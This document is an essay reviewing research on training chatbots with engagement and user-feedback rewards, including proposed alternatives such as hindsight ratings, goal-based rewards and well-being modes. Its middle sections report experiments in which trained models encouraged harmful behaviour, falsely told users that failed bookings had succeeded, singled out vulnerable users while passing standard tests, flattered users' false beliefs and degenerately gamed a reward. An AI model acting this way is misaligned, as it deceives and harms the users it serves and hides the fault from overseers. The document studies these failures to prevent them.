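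The 28% increase is small in absolute terms. Hearts started at about one per thousand replies, so it amounts to roughly three more hearts per 10,000 replies. It came with a 16% fall in scores from the helpfulness reward model, compared with 4% at the lower weight. The reward model for hearts was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people are perhaps most open to warmth and least likely to check what they are told.

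Votes on public websites show a similar pattern. *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.17 million answers on Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu, comparing each answer only with others to the same question. Answers with emotional appeal and memorable phrasing tended to get more votes, while explicit reasoning was weakly associated with fewer. The finding applies only partly to chatbots, because readers of a public answer may be looking for entertainment, while someone who asks a chatbot about a contract needs the reasoning.

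Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply already scores well on helpfulness, instead of adding the two scores. This would stop the assistant from replacing a useful answer with a fond farewell, provided the helpfulness score is sound.

The stated goal of Meta's work on AI characters was engagement. Nie and colleagues measured how regularly people used the characters over a week and how much active users used them. Of eight versions that Meta released between August 2024 and April 2025, seven improved on the baseline, by up to 8.8% on regularity and 19.4% on amount of use. But Nie and colleagues relied less on raw behaviour than Chai had. Their main reward came from trained annotators who judged which of two replies was more engaging. They also predicted whether the user would continue or give a thumbs up, but used these predictions only to choose training examples. They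 found behavioural data noisy even after heavy filtering, and left open how to use it directly in reinforcement learning.

Nie and colleagues' twelfth version failed, with the amount of use falling by 2.9%. The reward model trained on user conversations scored its replies above the previous version's 71% of the time, which was unusually high, while a second reward model, trained on internal conversations, did so only 44% of the time. The new version also used many more emojis. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had pushed the model into a region where the reward model was unreliable, and they now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning. This rule protects engagement from errors in the reward model, but it doesn't protect users whose interests conflict with engagement, because the tests that would expose a failure also measure engagement.

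### Manipulation in simulated conversations

Few companies would deliberately test on the public whether their training produces an assistant that manipulates people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested it with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. In each round, the model held thousands of conversations with users that another language model played, and that model also rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as having a thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as having a thumbs down, trained the model on both and began another round. They used about 130,000 opening situations in four settings:

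- In therapy conversations, users described a problem such as gambling, drug use or violence and wanted to give in to it. The model learned to encourage them.
- In booking conversations, users wanted a flight, hotel, restaurant table or event ticket, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see that it had. The model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of going.
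- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the later replies higher. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user held, however extreme.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. It also appeared when the researchers repeated the training with Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

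In these runs every user rewarded the harmful replies, which is implausible for therapy, because many people with a gambling problem would mark down a chatbot that told them to keep playing. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy setting with a population in which only some users rated harmful encouragement highly. The model saw notes about each user, much like the stored profile of an assistant with memory, and the notes described the users who gave those high ratings as gullible or overdependent. Even when these users made up 2% of the population, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else sensible advice.

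The model could learn to treat vulnerable users differently even when the notes did not mention gullibility. In one variant with equal numbers of both groups, the notes differed only in that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to use the colour to tell them apart. In another, the opening situations were identical and the model had to rely on how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and in 20% of conversations with the others. Any stored detail that correlates with a user's ratings can therefore become a cue for treating that user differently, and personalisation gives an assistant many such details.

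Standard tests mostly missed the change. Williams and colleagues ran two tests for sycophancy and one for toxic language on the trained models, and often found scores no worse than before training. When 2% of users were vulnerable, there was no difference in scores. A general test uses the same questions whoever the user is, so it can easily miss behaviour that depends on who the user seems to be.

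They tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, but this did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when the examples made up three quarters of the data. It did improve scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those would have thought the model was improving. They also had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead nudged users away from booking more often, which the filter was worse at catching.

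Asking the model to reason before it answered did not help much either. In its written reasoning, the model almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Williams and colleagues needed an extreme prompt to get detailed reasoning, and they warn that such text may not reflect how a model arrives at a reply.

### How far the simulation carries over

The most serious limit is that no real person took part. The researchers instructed the simulated users to reward certain kinds of harm, so the experiment cannot show how many real people would reward them. Some of the situations are also unrealistic. The booking tool failed every time, and in the advice setting a harmful choice reliably led to a good experience. Williams and colleagues acknowledge both limits and claim only that such behaviour can emerge in plausible conditions.

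Feedback was also far more plentiful than it is in a real product. Every simulated conversation had a rating, and the researchers selected the clearest cases. If 2% of a real assistant's users were vulnerable and 0.1% of replies got a reaction, only two in every 100,000 replies would go to a vulnerable user and get a reaction. A product that sends 100 million replies a day would still collect about 2,000 of these reactions. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that scarce feedback would slow this kind of learning in a large product, not prevent it.

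Evidence from real people is milder. On Meta AI, which also had a separate reward for safety, Han and colleagues found premature goodbyes and lower helpfulness. They saw a trade-off between safety and heart reactions, partly because people seldom put a heart on a refusal. Williams and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wen and others, in which models trained on human judgements became better at misleading the people who judged their answers to factual and coding questions. Those judges assessed single answers and the model had no information about them, so it could not adapt to one judge's weaknesses as it could with a user it has notes on.

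Williams and colleagues add that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms known to optimise for user feedback, including Chai's. They suggest that engagement training could have contributed, but companion apps may also attract more people in distress.

### How preference training amplifies agreement

The political conversations are an extreme form of sycophancy, which is agreement or praise that the evidence does not justify. Milder forms are common in assistants trained on human preferences, such as the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically when such training makes sycophancy worse.

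They start from a standard result about reinforcement learning that rewards high scores but penalises moving far from the original model. Ideally, such training changes the probability of each reply as follows:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

Here β measures how strongly training favours replies with higher reward. Suppose a user states a false belief, the original model agrees with it 30% of the time, and the reward model scores agreement at 1 and correction at 0.5. With β = 2, the share of replies that agree rises to 54%, and with β = 4, to 76%. A small bias in the reward can therefore cause a large bias in behaviour. If the original model had agreed only 1% of the time, the share at β = 2 would still be under 3%, because training would have few agreeing replies to amplify.

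When training optimises only weakly for reward, only the average rewards matter: sycophancy rises if replies that agree with a false belief score higher on average than replies that correct it. Under stronger optimisation, sycophancy can rise even when corrections have the higher average, because a few agreeing replies with very high scores may outweigh many good corrections.

Shapira and colleagues proved a matching result for best-of-N sampling, the method Chai used. Let g be 1 if a reply has some unwanted feature and 0 if not, and let U be the share of the model's possible replies that score no higher than this one. Choosing the best of N drafts changes the frequency of the feature by

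N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

The covariance is positive when the feature is more common among the top-scoring replies. In the example of Ana's notice period, where every question scores higher than every answer, the formula gives the rise from 30% to 76%. The formula applies to any reward, so it covers engagement as well as agreement.

They trace the biased reward to the people whose preferences trained it. If raters favour replies that share the user's view, the reward model learns to favour them too. In their computational experiments, such gaps in reward were common, and sycophancy moved in the direction expected from those gaps. They also derive a penalty on agreement that is just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its original level. To apply it, a developer needs a way to detect when a reply endorses a false belief, which is easier for arithmetic than for advice about a job.

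Researchers still dispute how much of the sycophancy in existing models comes from this training. They often measure sycophancy by having a user challenge a correct answer and counting how often the model changes it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that this count mixes up how strongly the user's claim moves the model and how confident the model was to begin with, since a model that was barely confident will switch after a slight push. According to the paper, training after the pre-training stage changes the model's confidence far more than it changes the effect of the claim, which would partly explain why earlier studies disagreed. This weakens some of the evidence that preference training makes models more deferential, but it does not conflict with Shapira and colleagues' mathematical theory, in which a model that almost never endorses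 the false belief also has little sycophancy to amplify.

### Why the reward favours changing the user

So far the user's preferences have stayed fixed, and the assistant has earned a better score by exploiting them. If its replies can change what the user wants, it can also raise its score by making the user easier to please.

In the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning, one fixed function scores every step. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replace it with a family of functions R_θ, where θ stands for what the person wants at the time and the system's actions can alter θ. A system that learns from feedback as it comes in then maximises a sum in which the standard itself can move:

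R_θ₁(step 1) + R_θ₂(step 2) + R_θ₃(step 3) + …

The system can increase the sum either by better meeting the person's current standard or by moving her to one that is easier to meet, and nothing in the formula distinguishes the two.

Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that Ana reads ten replies a week for ten weeks and that the developer counts thumbs up. She starts out wanting frank advice, which is hard to give well, and an assistant that keeps trying to give it gets four thumbs up a week, or 40 in all. Another assistant reassures her instead. She finds this a little hollow at first and gives it only three thumbs up a week for three weeks. Then she comes to want reassurance and gives it eight a week for the other seven, for a total of 65. Training on total feedback would favour the assistant that changed what she wanted, although its later replies are excellent only by her new standard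 and poor by the one she started with.

An assistant gains from changing users' preferences only if its training takes later feedback into account. Meta's training for its AI characters scored one reply at a time, so it did little to directly reward replies that got fewer thumbs up now but led to more later. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps of a conversation, but the training was unstable and they saw no significant increase in harm compared with training over one or two steps. The users in their experiments also had their weaknesses from the start, and the model had not changed their lasting preferences. The argument about influence is therefore better supported by theory than by evidence from assistants that people use.

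However, companies can introduce a longer horizon without designing one. If a provider compares two versions of an assistant by thirty-day retention and keeps the winner, it favours any effect that builds up over thirty days, including greater dependence. Frequent retraining may add to this. Nie and colleagues found that training on conversations with the latest version raised use by 10.6% compared with training on conversations with earlier versions. If a version has made its users more dependent, its successor is trained on conversations with those more dependent users.

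Forbidding bad influence would require defining it, and no obvious definition works well. Carroll and colleagues compared eight natural ways of defining what a system should maximise when preferences can change, and each either failed to rule out undesirable influence or made the system too cautious to be practical. If a developer scores an assistant by what Ana wanted at the start, it gets no credit for persuading her to try a choir in the new city, even if she comes to love singing there. If the developer scores it by what she wants at the end, an assistant that taught her to want reassurance gets the highest score.

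## Rewarding progress towards the user's goal

A developer who stops using continued conversation and hearts as rewards needs another score that reflects whether users got what they came for. For a task with a clear end, the user's reaction may supply it. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), which describes a small language model that learns from feedback while it works, turns reactions into scores in two steps. A language model first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result. Silence, sarcasm and thanks for the effort don't count. If so, the model scores the attempt 100 for exactly right, 80 for acceptable, 20 if one part missed what the user asked for, and 0 for wrong.

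Ana closed the app after the assistant told her how long her notice period was. Training on continued conversation would penalise that reply. This method would give it no score, so the developer couldn't learn from it.

A verdict on a whole conversation also doesn't show which reply led to it. *Prompt reinforcing for long-term planning of large language models* (2025) contrasts a single verdict at the end, which captures overall quality, with feedback on each turn. Feedback on each turn can locate the faulty reply, but it relies on a model's estimate of how the conversation will go.

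### Scoring a reply by what follows

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, made that estimate by simulating the rest of the conversation. Their method has four steps:

1. The assistant drafts a reply.
2. Another language model plays a user with a known goal and continues the conversation with the assistant for a few turns.
3. A formula scores the whole conversation, and the average over several simulated continuations becomes the reply's reward.
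4. The developer trains the assistant to prefer replies with higher rewards.

The formula is

score = task result − min(λ × length, 1) + interactivity

The first term, the task result, is based on a comparison of the final document, program or answer with a reference solution. The second term penalises the amount of text the user has to read and write, with λ setting the weight of the penalty. The third is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging the conversation was.

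Suppose, for illustration and leaving out interactivity for now, that a correct answer about Ana's notice period scores 1. The penalty for length is 0.1 if the assistant answers at once and 0.3 if it asks a question first. If the contract clause she has pasted gives the answer, answering at once scores 0.9 and asking first scores 0.7. If the notice period depends on how long she has worked there, which she hasn't mentioned, an immediate answer might be right only half the time. It would then score 0.4 on average, while asking first would still score 0.7. This reward favours asking only when the question is needed, whereas Chai's label could favour asking whether or not it is needed.

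The interactivity term can undo this. If the judge rated the conversation with the question 0.3 higher, asking would score 1.0 and not asking 0.9, even when the clause had settled the matter. A reward for reaching the goal can therefore still include a reward for engagement.

Wu and colleagues trained Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B model and tested it with simulated users on writing, coding and maths. Its task scores were on average 18.5% higher than those of the untrained model given a prompt that encouraged clarifying questions. This is a relative gain from a low base, with accuracy on hard maths problems rising from 12.5% to 16.5%. In a study with 201 people who each wrote a document with an assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6%, and people spent 10.4% less time than with the untrained model. A company that judged its assistant by time spent would have counted this as a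 worse result. Participants had to exchange at least eight turns, so the study can't show whether they would have stopped sooner if they could.

On a separate set of questions, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%, but it answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%. Wu and colleagues did not test whether the interactivity term caused this drop.

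### A standard from the user's own reflection

No reference solution exists for whether Ana should take the job, so the standard has to come from her. A box in the settings page is unlikely to be enough, because people often describe their preferences badly. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, used a dialogue to help people work out what they meant:

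1. The person names a quality that an AI agent should have, such as respectfulness. The system sorts recorded examples of the agent's behaviour into groups and shows one from each.
2. The person says whether each example has the quality, and why.
3. A language model guesses which features the person is relying on and suggests others. The person responds, and goes back to the examples if their view has changed.
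4. The system asks about the example it is least sure of. It measures uncertainty as 1 − |p − q|, where p and q are the probabilities it gives to "respectful" and "disrespectful".
5. The language model reads the whole dialogue and judges new examples. Its judgement is the reward.

In the first study, 21 people judged whether an agent that picked apples in a simple grid world behaved respectfully. After about 16 minutes of dialogue, the system matched their judgements with a balanced accuracy of 68%, where guessing would score 50%. A version without reflective questions scored 59%. A conventional model trained on everyone's judgements together scored 48%, because people meant different things by respect.

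The second study asked nine people whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. The scores were 65% with reflection and 53% without. People agreed more on this question, and simple conventional models scored higher, at 77% to 79%, once they had 30 examples from each person. Reflection seems most useful when people differ and can each judge only a few examples. Blair and colleagues tested only how well the reward matched people's judgements in these two settings, so its value for training a conversational assistant is unknown.

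Seven of the 21 people changed their view enough to go back to the examples. Goals like Ana's change too, often for good reasons. Her employer may give her another week, or her partner may find there is no work in the new city. An assistant rewarded for getting her to a decision by Friday should drop that target when she does. But if the assistant is always rewarded for progress towards her latest goal, it can raise its score by talking her into an easier one. Even in Blair and colleagues' study, the system's suggestions shaped some people's definitions.

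A developer could let Ana change her goal at any time, but train on the replies that led up to the change only after she had confirmed it and given her reason in a separate exchange. This would weaken the assistant's incentive to steer her, but it would also exclude some good advice from training.

### Judging advice after its outcome

However carefully Ana sets the standard, she knows little on Friday about how her choice will turn out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares training on ratings that people give before they learn the outcome with training on ratings they give afterwards. In its main setting, a simulated shopper asks a chatbot about three products and decides whether to buy one. Only the chatbot can see the products' features. In ordinary training, the shopper rates the chatbot straight away. In the paper's method, the shopper rates it after a language model has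 simulated the outcome, for example that the new television lacks the 8K resolution the shopper needed.

The two ratings estimate different quantities:

immediate rating ≈ expected benefit, given what the shopper now believes

hindsight rating ≈ expected benefit, given the simulated state of the world

The chatbot can raise the first, but not the second, by making the shopper too optimistic, because the simulation of the product doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims. So even if the simulation is inaccurate, the chatbot has no incentive to distort the shopper's beliefs.

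Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use a chatbot trained in one of these ways. They scored benefit as 0 if the person bought nothing, −1 if the product they bought lacked the required feature, and otherwise as the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. They measured regret by whether buyers chose to return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
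|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that asked only for a rating at the end of the chat would have seen no difference between a chatbot that helped people and one that misled them. The result is strong for purchases where one checkable fact decides the outcome. But whether Ana will be glad she moved depends on her manager, her partner and much else that a simulation can't reliably predict. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions with many stages would need a more elaborate method.

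### Few answers and many causes

Instead of simulating the outcome, developers can wait and ask users about it. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar, Tay and Vold, 2026) proposes that users who opt in should answer questions days or weeks later. Developers would use the answers first to evaluate an assistant and then, where the answers prove valid, to train it.

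The main difficulty is credit assignment, which means working out how much each reply contributed to the outcome. Ana's outcome comes three months after her conversation, she may never report it, and the assistant was only one influence on it.

Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that 10,000 users discuss a serious decision in one month. If 20% agree to a follow-up and 15% of those answer it three months later, the company gets

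10,000 × 0.20 × 0.15 = 300 answers

If each conversation had 40 replies, these 300 answers would have to account for 12,000 replies. A label based on whether the user wrote again would cover all 400,000 replies from the same month.

If the company compares two versions of the assistant, it has 150 answers for each. If about 70% of people are satisfied, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 10 percentage points. The company would need about 3,700 answers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3 points, which means about 122,000 users having such conversations with each version. A very large provider could collect that many answers to choose between two finished versions, but it still would not know which replies to reward.

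The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. If 60% of users are satisfied and satisfied users are twice as likely to answer, 75% of the answers will be positive. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025), a pilot of a mental-health chatbot, reports that users' depression scores at the start did not predict who skipped later surveys. This is slightly reassuring, but people the chatbot hadn't helped could still have been more likely to stop answering.

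Improvements with other causes can also look like the assistant's effect. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) measured how users of Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI, changed over their first four weeks. People often look for help when they feel worst, so many would have improved in that time anyway. A developer who rewarded every conversation that preceded an improvement would partly be rewarding the assistant for natural recovery.

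### When a predictor becomes the target

Data on outcomes is scarce and arrives late, so developers are tempted to predict outcomes from what they can measure immediately. Economists have a method for this, the surrogate index, which combines several short-term measures to estimate a long-term effect sooner. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026), a framework for evaluating engagement with conversational AI, cites this method.

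A developer can also use a prediction to divide credit between replies. Suppose the predicted chance that Ana will be satisfied in three months starts at 50% and moves to 60%, 55% and 70% after three replies. The replies get 10, −5 and 15 points. Adding these credits to the final outcome in the right way speeds up learning without changing which behaviour is best. If the outcome never arrives and the developer trains on the prediction alone, the prediction becomes a new proxy.

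Suppose the company finds that 80% of users who end a conversation with words like "that settles it" are satisfied three months later, compared with 50% of the rest. At first, 40% of users say such things, so the predictor correctly forecasts that 62% will be satisfied. The company then trains the assistant to raise the forecast, and it learns to press people for a conclusion. Now 80% of users say the matter is settled, and the forecast rises to 74%. But the extra 40% said so only because the assistant pressed them, and they are no more likely to be satisfied than before. Actual satisfaction is still 62%, or lower if some of them decided too soon. The company would discover the error only by collecting new follow-up answers after the change.

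Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, faced this problem while training Ash. They used return visits as the long-term outcome because they considered symptom surveys too burdensome to run at scale and too prone to bias from people dropping out. Their reward model makes predictions over different periods for 25 kinds of user behaviour, including gaining an insight, agreeing with the assistant, complaining and coming back. Each reply's score is a weighted sum of these predictions. They tested different weights on simulated conversations, using a separate model to estimate whether the user would return.

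Rewarding only the predictions of return visits raised the estimated return rate by 0.8 percentage points, while rewarding a mixture of 26 predictions raised it by 1.5. Rewarding only user agreement achieved 95% of the mixture's gain, but the simulated users wrote shorter messages and disclosed less. One training method produced an assistant that mostly repeated the word "later". Its estimated return rate still rose by 7.0 points, compared with 5.7 for the method Zhu and colleagues chose for release. They caught the fault because they tracked other behaviour, such as complaints, and read the conversations.

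They then ran the chosen version for three weeks with about 6,700 users, and the old version with as many others. The share of users who returned within a week rose by 2.6 percentage points. Users expressed more positive feelings, reported more insights, and agreed with and praised the assistant more. Sessions were 19% shorter, which is some evidence that the new version didn't simply prolong conversations. But the trial did not measure symptoms, so it can't show whether people got better.

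### Engagement as a constraint

An assistant that nobody opens helps nobody, so a developer has reason to keep some measure of use. Zhu and colleagues describe returning as a precondition for clinical benefit. They include return visits in the reward and use signals of welfare to limit how the assistant may increase them. A developer who puts the user's goal first would do the reverse:

maximise progress towards the goal, provided that the return rate stays above a floor

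The standard way to train on such a rule is to maximise

progress + μ × (return rate − floor)

and adjust the weight μ during training. It rises while the return rate is below the floor and falls towards zero when the rate is above it. Engagement beyond the floor then earns the assistant nothing. With a fixed weight, by contrast, more engagement can always compensate for less progress.

| Version (illustrative) | Users who reach their goal | Users who return | Sum |
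|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 35% | 97 |
| B | 58% | 44% | 102 |
| C | 45% | 60% | 105 |

A company that adds the two percentages chooses C, where fewer than half of users reach their goal. If it instead requires a return rate of at least 40%, it chooses B. That minimum still excludes A, which helps the most users, and a minimum of 50% would lead back to C. For a decision that people make once, a low return rate may even be a good sign.

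An average can also hide losses for some users. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) used logs to estimate the effect of a coaching assistant always using its software tools rather than never using them. The assistant's estimated objective score rose in three of four user groups, but satisfaction fell in two of those three. A developer who sets a minimum for satisfaction should check it for each group.

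### A mode optimised for well-being

Anderson, Kumar, Tay and Vold want providers to offer at least one widely available mode optimised for users' long-term well-being. Users would have to opt in, and ordinary preference training would remain the default for work such as coding and summarising. Within the well-being mode, a user could choose the assistant's role: a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks the problem through with the user, or a coach that challenges the user when it matters.

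If Ana asks on Thursday night for ten more neighbourhoods to look at, a concierge would list them. A collaborator might ask which facts about a neighbourhood could still change her decision. A coach would remind her that she wanted to decide by Friday and ask what is holding her back. An assistant that responds with a question should briefly explain why, and still produce the list if she insists. It should also notice patterns over a conversation, such as repeated requests for reassurance or growing distress, and slow down or suggest outside help.

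*Position* ranks the signals for training such a mode by the resources they require. Features of single replies that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty, require the least. Models that predict a conversation's eventual outcome require more, and comparing whole conversations by the regret or clarity that people report later requires the most.

Supporting a user's well-being is a different aim from meeting their stated goals. *Position* defines well-being as how far an interaction supports a person's longer-term functioning and life outcomes, beyond how they feel at the time. If Ana decides on Friday but does so in haste and is miserable for a year, the assistant has met her stated goal without serving her well-being. But she may choose a punishing job because it matters to her, and score lower for a time on the Satisfaction with Life Scale, one of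 the questionnaires that the paper recommends for evaluation. An assistant trained on that score would have an incentive to talk her out of a choice she endorses.

This is the basis of the objection that the proposal is paternalistic because it lets a provider override people's choices for their own good. The objection is stronger against a change in training than against a single piece of advice, because Ana can reject advice but can't see a tendency that training has built into every reply. Anderson and colleagues answer that users would choose the mode, see the reasons for any challenge, and be able to overrule it or leave, and that providers would have to disclose what each mode is optimised for. They concede that defaults and labels can still steer people and say that someone should audit these too.

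They also argue that training on immediate approval, engagement or retention already shapes people's lives without such checks. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the present objective is neutral, but it doesn't show that a provider's idea of well-being would be better. They concede too much to the critics with their comparison to a parent who refuses a child sweets, because a provider has no such authority over Ana. Their comparison with a mentor suits an adult better, since she can choose a mentor and ignore the advice. A coach that challenges her only on the basis of her stated goals comes closest to such a mentor.

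Stated goals can't be the only standard, though. Some people want help to starve themselves or to deceive a partner, and an assistant rewarded only for progress would get better at helping with both. The paper proposes constraints for harm to other people. Harm to the user is harder to handle, because adults are entitled to take risks with their own lives. A developer could set a firm limit for grave dangers and otherwise let the assistant object once, explain why, and then help. The assistant would then help Ana with her risky career move, even if it objected first.

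Waiting longer before asking about satisfaction doesn't remove the incentive to create dependence. If Ana starts consulting the assistant before every email to her new manager, she may report high satisfaction and no regret three months later, partly because it has kept reassuring her. The well-being mode is meant to detect reliance on the assistant in ordinary decisions. If it only flags that reliance and satisfaction is still rewarded, training will favour dependence whenever dependent users are more satisfied. The developer would need to include a limit on dependence in the training objective, with an exemption for reliance that people knowingly choose.

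Some critics would build the coach into the product with a menu and a suitable prompt, without retraining the model. That would be quicker to change and easier to govern. Anderson and colleagues reply that training for approval will keep undermining such instructions. Wu and colleagues' results give this limited support. Prompting their model to ask clarifying questions raised its maths accuracy from 11% to 12.5%, while training raised it to 16.5%, and the prompted model sometimes asked unnecessary questions. But maths problems have right answers to train on, while a coach for decisions like Ana's would have to learn mostly from those few late survey replies.

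## Inferring goals the user has not stated

A developer who wants to reward progress towards the user's goal has to know what the goal is, and users often don't state it. Ana has told the assistant about her job offer and her Friday deadline, but not that her father is ill. On Wednesday evening she writes that she keeps going back and forth about the offer. The assistant has to reply without knowing whether she wants help deciding, reassurance that things will turn out well, or just company for half an hour.

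### Acting on a guess

Suppose the assistant assigns a probability of 0.5 to "wants to decide", 0.3 to "wants reassurance" and 0.2 to "wants company". It can send a balanced analysis, offer reassurance or start an open-ended chat. Each cell in the illustrative table shows how well a reply would serve her, from 0 to 1, followed by how many more turns of conversation it would lead to.

| Reply | Wants to decide (0.5) | Wants reassurance (0.3) | Wants company (0.2) | Expected service | Expected further turns |
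|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced analysis | 0.9; 2 turns | 0.3; 3 turns | 0.2; 3 turns | 0.58 | 2.5 |
| Reassurance | 0.2; 4 turns | 0.9; 6 turns | 0.5; 5 turns | 0.47 | 4.8 |
| Open-ended chat | 0.1; 6 turns | 0.4; 7 turns | 0.9; 12 turns | 0.35 | 7.5 |

The expected service weights each number by the probability of the goal. For the balanced analysis it is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.58

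An assistant optimised for Ana's goals sends the balanced analysis, while one optimised for engagement starts an open-ended chat, the reply that serves her worst. Both assistants have the same beliefs about her, so a more accurate picture of her would not lead them to choose the same reply. In this example, her goal does not affect the engagement-optimised assistant's choice, because open-ended chat leads to the most turns whichever goal she has. With different numbers, information about her goal might help that assistant, but only by predicting what would keep her talking.

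### Updating the guess

Bayesian inference takes in the assistant's present beliefs and a new piece of evidence, such as a message or a choice, and produces revised beliefs:

new probability of a goal ∝ old probability × P(evidence | goal)

Suppose Ana's next message asks whether she is mad to leave a good job. The assistant estimates that 20% of people who want to decide would write something like this, as would 60% of those who want reassurance and 30% of those who want company. Multiplying its earlier probabilities by these estimates and rescaling gives 0.29 for deciding, 0.53 for reassurance and 0.18 for company. Reassurance now has an expected service of 0.62, against 0.46 for the balanced analysis, so one message has made reassurance the best reply. The result depends heavily on the three percentages, which nobody has measured.

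Researchers have studied this inference in flight booking, where a few features describe every option. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) represents a user's preferences as weights on features such as price and carrier. The system updates its estimate of these weights each time the user says something, so it can later choose among new flights without instructions. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) uses a task in which a language model recommends one of three flights. It separates the model's beliefs about the user, the rule that turns those beliefs into choice probabilities, and the recommendation. This matters because a model with wrong beliefs can still recommend the right flight, and a developer who checks only recommendations may not notice until the options change.

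Bayes' rule can only move probability between goals already on the system's list. If "stay within two hours of my father" isn't on the list, its probability stays at zero however many questions the system asks about train times. A language model can help by adding goals in ordinary words, but it may still leave out the one that matters.

### Deciding whether to ask

An assistant bases a clarifying question on its beliefs about the user's goal, and the answer narrows those beliefs. If a question would reveal Ana's goal, the assistant could then send the reply that suits it, which would be worth 0.9 to her whichever goal she has. Without the question, the expected value is 0.58, so asking is worthwhile if the time and irritation take away less than 0.32.

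A less informative question is worth less. Suppose the assistant asks only whether she wants to settle the matter tonight. "Yes" means she wants to decide, while "no" means she wants either reassurance or company, with odds of 3 to 2 in favour of reassurance. Reassurance is the best reply to "no" and serves her 0.74 on average. Expected service rises to 0.82, so the question is worth 0.24.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that makes this comparison before each reply:

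1. A language model proposes several readings of the user's request and scores how well each fits the conversation.
2. The model drafts possible questions, simulates the user's answer under each reading, and estimates how good its next action would then be.
3. It subtracts the cost of reading the question and writing the answer.
4. It asks only if the result is higher than the value of acting at once.

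They tested the method on simulated household tasks in which a user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With profiles of other users as examples, the method satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. Without the examples, the method satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as an assistant that always asked, while asking one eleventh as many questions.

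Many systems instead ask the question that most reduces their uncertainty. That can waste the user's time, because some uncertainty makes no difference to the reply. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, two such methods were almost as accurate as the one that weighed the value of an answer, but with OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. When users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method asked fewer questions and relied on the corrections. This suits a comparison of rents, which Ana can correct in one message, but not advice to hand in her notice.

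Longer reasoning was no substitute for the calculation. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions and seemed to use the extra reasoning to improve its answer to its first reading of the request. Other work suggests that models have a usable signal of their own uncertainty. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), three models followed instructions to place pieces, and all of them asked more often when their stated beliefs were more spread out. GPT-5 asked most, and nearly all the questions named the piece in doubt.

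Sometimes an assistant should check the facts instead of asking the user. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) describes a way to help an agent choose between the two. A model writes out plausible versions of the user's underlying goal, one at a time, and proposes a next action for each. For example, if the assistant is unsure of Ana's notice period, it should read the contract rather than ask her.

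Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested only simulated users who each had a definite intention and could report it. Their method also looks only one question ahead. Ana may not know whether she wants analysis or comfort, and if she says "analysis" because it sounds more sensible, the assistant will become confident in the wrong goal.

### Assistance games

An assistance game is a mathematical model of two players, a user and an assistant, who share a reward that depends on the user's goal θ. The user knows θ and the assistant doesn't. The method takes in a set of possible goals and a model of how people act when they pursue each one. It produces a policy, which is a rule for what the assistant should do after any history of events. The assistant maximises the expected value of

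R(step 1; θ) + γ × R(step 2; θ) + γ² × R(step 3; θ) + …

where γ is at most 1 and reduces the weight of later steps. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trace the idea to papers from 2014 and 2016.

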